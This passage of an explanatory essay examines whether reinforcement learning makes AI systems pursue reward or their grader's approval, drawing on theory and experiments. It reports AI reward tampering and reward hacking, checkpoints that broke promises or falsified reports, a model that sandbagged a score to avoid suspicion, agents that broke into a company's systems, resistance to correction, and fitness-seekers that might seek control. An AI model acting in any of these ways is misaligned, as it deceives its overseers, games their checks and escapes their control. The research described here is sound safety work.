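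In a later note, he restricted the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which have no component for predicting the consequences of actions. He also withdrew the general statement that reward strengthens whatever computation came before it, and now writes that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation. He accepts that AIXI maximizes reward in theory.

### Exploration and learning to learn

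Critics replied that limited exploration protects the intended goal only if reward and task completion agree almost perfectly. Suppose the operator overrates confident answers, so that in one episode in twenty a worse but more confident answer scores 1 and the better answer scores 0.8. A network that chooses the answer it predicts will score highest will receive, on average, 0.01 more reward per episode than one that chooses the better answer. Training will favour the first network even though nobody has tampered with the memory.

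I find this reply convincing about the operator's opinion, but not about the memory cell. Training would favour a network that follows the cell over one that follows the score only if the two numbers differed in some training episodes and the network gained by anticipating the difference.

One commenter suggested an experiment in which an agent does a simple task near its starting point, and a pattern of distant buttons later sets its reward. In 99% of episodes the pattern reflects whether the agent succeeded at the task, and in the other 1% it is random. The commenter expected that if pressing buttons at random usually gave a very bad reward, ordinary policy-gradient agents would learn the task and never touch the buttons. He expected an algorithm designed to explore to find and set them. Turner said he would make roughly the same predictions, so at least part of the dispute is about which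 algorithms developers will use for advanced systems.

*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum discussion of Turner's essay, contains an objection that applies even to model-free training. A simple network with no input chooses between two levers and learns to pull the left one, which gives more reward. If someone then stops the training and swaps the levers, the network keeps pulling left, so it doesn't pursue reward even though reward shaped its behaviour.

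A recurrent network, which has a memory, can learn something different when trained with the same algorithm if its input includes its past rewards and the levers sometimes swap during training. After training, when its weights are fixed, it responds to a swap by pulling the wrong lever about five times and then switching to the other.

Bayes' rule can account for the delay. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, so a failure on the lever that was good is four times as likely if the levers have swapped. Five failures in a row then multiply the odds of a swap by 4⁵, or 1,024, which makes a swap with a prior probability of 0.001 slightly more likely than not. A model-free algorithm can therefore produce a network that acts like a Bayesian agent inferring where its reward comes from.

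This network follows the rewards reported in its input. If an experimenter reported false rewards, the network would follow those, because it has no other information about the payoffs. Many networks receive no such reports. A language model, for example, usually has to infer from the task what the program or person scoring its output will reward.

On the podcast Hear This Idea, Cohen gave a related reply when asked about Turner's essay. He suggested avoiding the word "reward" and asking which observations an agent treats as information about its goal. A chatbot that has to find out what each user wants might learn to treat remarks such as "perfect, that's great" as information about its goal. Because the remarks reach it through a physical channel, it would then have a reason to interfere with that channel, whatever we call its goal.

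Cohen regards "it just wants to win at chess" and "it believes that reward comes from winning at chess" as two descriptions of the same agent. He prefers the second because it draws attention to how strong a bias the agent needs to ignore the alternatives. This seems right for an agent still learning its goal from what it observes. But if a network has finished training and gets no further information about its goal, it isn't clear what test could show that it has a belief about reward as well as a habit of playing to win.

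The hosts also asked about evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants but produced few people who pursue that goal. Cohen answered that evolution is slow and can test changes only on real lives, so it has not had time to adapt people to sperm banks. He said a training algorithm with a learned model of the world could simulate a situation like that, or an opportunity to alter the reward, and train the policy on it in advance. However, this answer relies on a model-based method, which Turner's note excludes.

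### Desires attached to a world-model

Steven Byrnes argues in *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* that even an agent that plans with a world-model need not plan for reward. The agent he describes learns a model of the world and, separately, how desirable each thing in that model is. It then plans for whatever it finds desirable. When a reward differs from what the agent expected, a simple rule mechanically updates the desirability of whatever the agent was thinking about at that moment.

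The agent's desires attach to parts of its world-model, so it can come to desire the reward signal only once the model includes that signal. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive for reward, in which the agent wants more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, in which it wants nothing else. He suggests that if reward corresponds to pleasure, almost everyone has the weak drive and almost nobody has the strong one.

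He gives several reasons why the strong drive may not develop. The most interesting is that the first good predictor of reward tends to keep the credit for it. For example, a child learns that candy is rewarding and later learns that candy causes certain signals in the brain. By then the thought of candy already predicts the reward, so the updating rule has no error to correct, and the child doesn't come to want the brain signals.

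In the typed-score example, suppose the agent predicts reward by adding two learned values, one for "the operator gave a 1" and one for "the cell holds a 1". After each step, the learning rule adds a tenth of the prediction error to the value of each statement that was true. The agent learns about the operator first, and that value rises to 1. When it later learns about the cell, it already predicts every reward correctly, so the learned value for the cell stays at 0.

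When the fault occurs, the operator gives a 0 but the cell holds a 1, so the agent receives 1 when it expected 0, and the value for the cell rises to 0.1. Over the next steps without a fault, the agent expects slightly too much reward, and both values shrink until they settle at 0.95 for the operator and 0.05 for the cell. The cell's value of 0.05 is a weak drive in Byrnes's sense. The cell has the larger value only after 14 such faults, with enough steps without a fault in between. The data move this agent in the same direction as the Bayesian one, but much more slowly.

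The agent may also resist the push. Byrnes expects that an agent that can plan ahead will by default protect its present desires, and will therefore sabotage the updating rule if it can. An agent that wanted the operator's approval might then avoid any situation where approval and the cell's value differed, much as a person might avoid an addictive drug. It would not tamper with the memory, but it would also resist its designers if they tried to correct its desires.

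### A world-model with no goal of its own

Byrnes considers agents whose programmers built in a world-model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a world-model, even if its programmers didn't build one in.

Their agent is a policy that takes the history and a goal and returns an action. A goal can be a sequence of up to $n$ steps, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. The agent must succeed with at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible probability, for every such goal. Let $P$ be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Anyone who can query the policy can then work out an estimate $\hat P$ that satisfies

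$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and see which it pursues. Suppose it can aim for either at most $k$ high scores from 50 short answers or more than $k$. If a short answer gets a high score 80% of the time, a competent agent will switch goals when $k$ is about 40, so the switching point reveals the probability of a high score.

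When $P$ is 0.5 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 for $n = 51$ and about 0.011 for $n = 5{,}001$. Rare events are harder to recover. If $P$ is 0.01 and $n$ is 51, the bound is 0.021, which is larger than $P$ itself, so the recovered model could assign the event zero probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is competent only at goals about the immediate result of its next action, its policy need not contain any information about these probabilities.

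The theorem assumes that the agent observes the whole state, that the rules never change and that every state can be reached from every other. The last condition rules out irreversible acts, such as destroying the computer or securing a reward permanently. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the requirement of full observation. It also shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough for the proof.

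None of this shows what an agent will pursue when nobody gives it a goal, because the theorem treats the goal as an input to the policy and its environment has no reward function. In the typed-score example, "make the cell hold a 1" and "earn a 1 from the operator" would both be goals that the agent could achieve on request. The Bayesian theorems allow an agent to be ignorant of what untried actions do, but this agent must know what the overwriting command does to be competent at the first goal. An agent that follows the operator and an agent that follows the cell could both plan with that knowledge.

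Richens and colleagues note that planning derives a policy from a world-model and a goal, and that inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a policy and a world-model. Their theorem derives a world-model from a policy and a goal. Because it requires the goal as an input, it doesn't replace experiments on the behaviour of a trained network whose goal is unknown.

### The first experiments

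In the coin experiment that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022, an agent ran to the end of the level and ignored the coin. This shows that a network can learn a feature that happened to go along with reward, but not which feature this agent learned. It might have been heading for the end of the level, or it might have had a habit of running right. Putting the end of the level on the left would distinguish these explanations. The experiment doesn't test whether networks learn to pursue the reward source, because the agent could affect the reward only by playing.

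*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024) trained a language model on a series of tasks that it could game in increasingly serious ways, then gave it a task in which it could change its own reward. The model sometimes did so, without any training on that last task. This comes closer to the record model, but a general habit of exploiting loopholes would produce the same behaviour. A better test would let the model change either of two numbers, one that sets its reward and one that looks just as important but has no effect. A model that pursues the reward source should change only the first.

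A November 2025 study by Anthropic examined reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored) in the environments the company uses to train its products. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite the study among the evidence that training on overt reward hacking makes models behave worse in unrelated situations. They suggest that such models come to treat the grader's approval as separate from doing the task.

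A learned habit of breaking rules could also explain that result, especially where the unrelated situations offer no reward. Developers can partly prevent the spread to those situations by telling the model during training that the hack is acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The same actions can earn reward with or without this instruction. If the instruction still changes what the model learns, the rewards alone don't determine the result. To test whether the model pursues approval in particular, researchers would have to change what it expects the grader to approve of while keeping the task the same.

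### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research ran an experiment of this kind. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

The researchers trained models on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks, that took the grader's preferences for granted. The documents described what the grader rewards but never how AI models behave, so the models couldn't just copy behaviour they had read about. The researchers didn't state the preferences in the prompt because a capable model may recognize the statement as a test. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 treated a stated conflict between grader and user as a test and wrote the code in the user's style.

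A single invented preference wasn't enough. A model that learns that the grader likes a certain coding style may infer that users like it too, and adopt it for their sake. So the researchers made two copies of each model. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred style $f$ and that some other authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. For the other copy they reversed the preferences. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the rates at which the two copies use style $f$, the measure is

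$$\Delta_f = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model follows the grader. The logarithms stop the measure from shrinking when a style is already very common or very rare.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming problems, the method correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On the other three sets of tasks, it wrongly showed the user-pleasing version leaning slightly toward the grader. They attribute this to weak training of that version and to the original model's lean toward the grader. They may be right, but this makes a small gap hard to interpret.

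They then tested four checkpoints, or saved stages, from the reinforcement learning of OpenAI's o3 model, none of which had received safety training. Using three harmless choices of style, such as single or double quotation marks, they made 36 altered versions of each checkpoint and ran them on 14 sets of coding tasks. The average gap in favour of the grader grew during training. The gaps between pairs of other authorities changed comparatively little, so the later checkpoints had not simply become more responsive to authority in general. The gap in favour of the grader clearly grew on two of the four main sets of tasks, but the results were mixed on the other two.

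In another version of the experiment, which concerned honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish its task. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The first two columns of figures show how often each checkpoint broke its promise, and the last shows the resulting gap in log-odds.

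| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's rate was already close to 87% before it trained on any of the documents. Training on documents that described a grader that rewards only finished tasks left the rate about the same, so the checkpoint may have already expected such a grader. The same pattern appeared in a second test, in which the model could avoid trouble by falsifying a report.

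A fixed habit can't explain the change from 87% to 9%, because both copies faced the same task and differed only in what they had read about the two authorities. A wish to serve the developer can't explain it either, because the late checkpoint went against the developer's stated preference. This result is the best evidence so far that ordinary reinforcement learning can make a network pursue its grader's verdict.

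The grader's verdict corresponds to the operator's score in the typed-score example. The verdict comes before the stored number, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Researchers could separate them with documents about a fault that replaces certain verdicts before they reach the training algorithm. If the grader approves of one style but the fault causes the other to be rewarded, a model that follows the reward source should choose the rewarded style. The experiment also can't distinguish seeking approval for its own sake from seeking it to avoid modification, and Højmark and colleagues count both as reward-seeking.

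### Reward hackers and incidents

A model can exploit a flaw in its tests without pursuing reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always skips difficult tests because doing so worked in training. Conversely, a model that pursues the grader's approval may behave well as long as good behaviour earns it.

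They applied their method to two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, had trained to hack rewards. On one choice of coding style, the average difference between the two copies of gpt-oss-120b rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, it rose from 2 to 15 points. Neither model had learned anything about this style from hacking, so learning to hack had also made them respond more to the grader in general. The smaller change in Kimi K2.5 suggests that hacking can also remain mostly a narrow habit.

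Some models have also reasoned about their graders without any special training. In one test, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but stray data in the prompt mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose this example for its clarity, but across their tests for reward-seeking, the early and late checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42% of cases. The model could have answered 4 because it was pursuing the grader's approval, or because it habitually obeys whatever the prompt says about scoring. Changing the model's beliefs by means other than the prompt would help distinguish these explanations.

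Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers to a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution. It reasoned that a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A model that wanted only the highest score on that task, and saw no risk in taking it, would have submitted the perfect solution. Repeating the task with a credible guarantee that nobody would check might show whether the model was protecting its score or something else.

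During the training of Claude Fable 5, a later Anthropic model, researchers found an internal representation of the grader. When they interfered with it, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This shows that the model used the representation to earn reward, but the representation could concern the grader's verdict, the stored number or only clues about which tasks are easy to exploit. Researchers could distinguish these possibilities by comparing the representation's activity in cases where the three differ.

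In July 2026, during a test of their hacking ability, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed driven mainly by a wish to understand how the test's scorer worked. They could have been pursuing a score and needed to know what produces it, or they could have learned in training to look for the grader at the start of any task. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by repeating the test in a sealed simulation and giving the agents a full description of the scorer. Agents that wanted the information for the sake of the score should stop looking for it, while agents that search out of habit might continue.

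### Other things that training might select for

If training favours networks that pursue reward, it may favour several similar goals equally. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls these goals fitness-seeking. A fitness-seeker pursues its own selection by the training process, or a close cause of that selection. Its goal might be to get a high reward in the current episode, to have its current action strongly reinforced, or to be the model that the developers deploy.

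In policy-gradient training, the total of later rewards determines how much the algorithm strengthens the action at step $t$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma\, r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor. Language models often receive a single reward at the end of an episode. With no discounting, $G_t$ is then the same for every action, and a network that pursues $G_t$ for its current action behaves exactly like one that pursues the reward for the whole episode. Training can't distinguish them, but they might act differently if they could take over the reward system. Redwood Research considers the first kind less likely to try, since it's very hard to take over anything with one action.

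Episode length matters for the same reason the planning horizon did in the camera example. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward* contrasts a model that cares about reward in the current episode with one that cares about reward for every model that shares its weights. The second model has much more to gain from lasting control.

Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* is also relevant to the record model. Developers may store a reward in a log file as well as using it in training. Changing only the log would not make the model's behaviour more likely, so training can favour a motive for tampering only if the tampering changes the number that the training algorithm uses. A network could still learn to pursue the logged number if the two numbers always agreed in training.

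*Fitness-Seekers* proposes an "honest test" in which developers give a model real control over its own training in an isolated container and tell it so. A model that pursues only reward in the current episode should set that reward to its maximum, even if it expects the developers to reject it afterwards, while a model that seeks deployment should decline. The test comes closer than the o3 experiment to measuring pursuit of the reward source, but it works only if the model believes the offer. If developers used the results for training, the model might learn to distrust such offers.

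Redwood Research says it is far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise, and its *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes itself as speculation. A critic in the forum discussion of *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argued that the paper's classification of motivations predicts little about safety, because each kind could lead to good or bad behaviour after training. He thought it more useful to study which motivations a network is likely to have before selection acts on them, and added that developers now shape motivations directly through natural text, whereas the theory concentrates on abstract reward.

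The reply accepted the first point as technically true, but held that a fitness-seeker would probably behave much as it did in training, and would be far less dangerous than a model that seeks reward only to gain power later. It partly accepted the point about text, noting that much of the training meant to make models safe also uses reinforcement learning. The o3 experiment doesn't settle this disagreement, because it used checkpoints from before any of that training.
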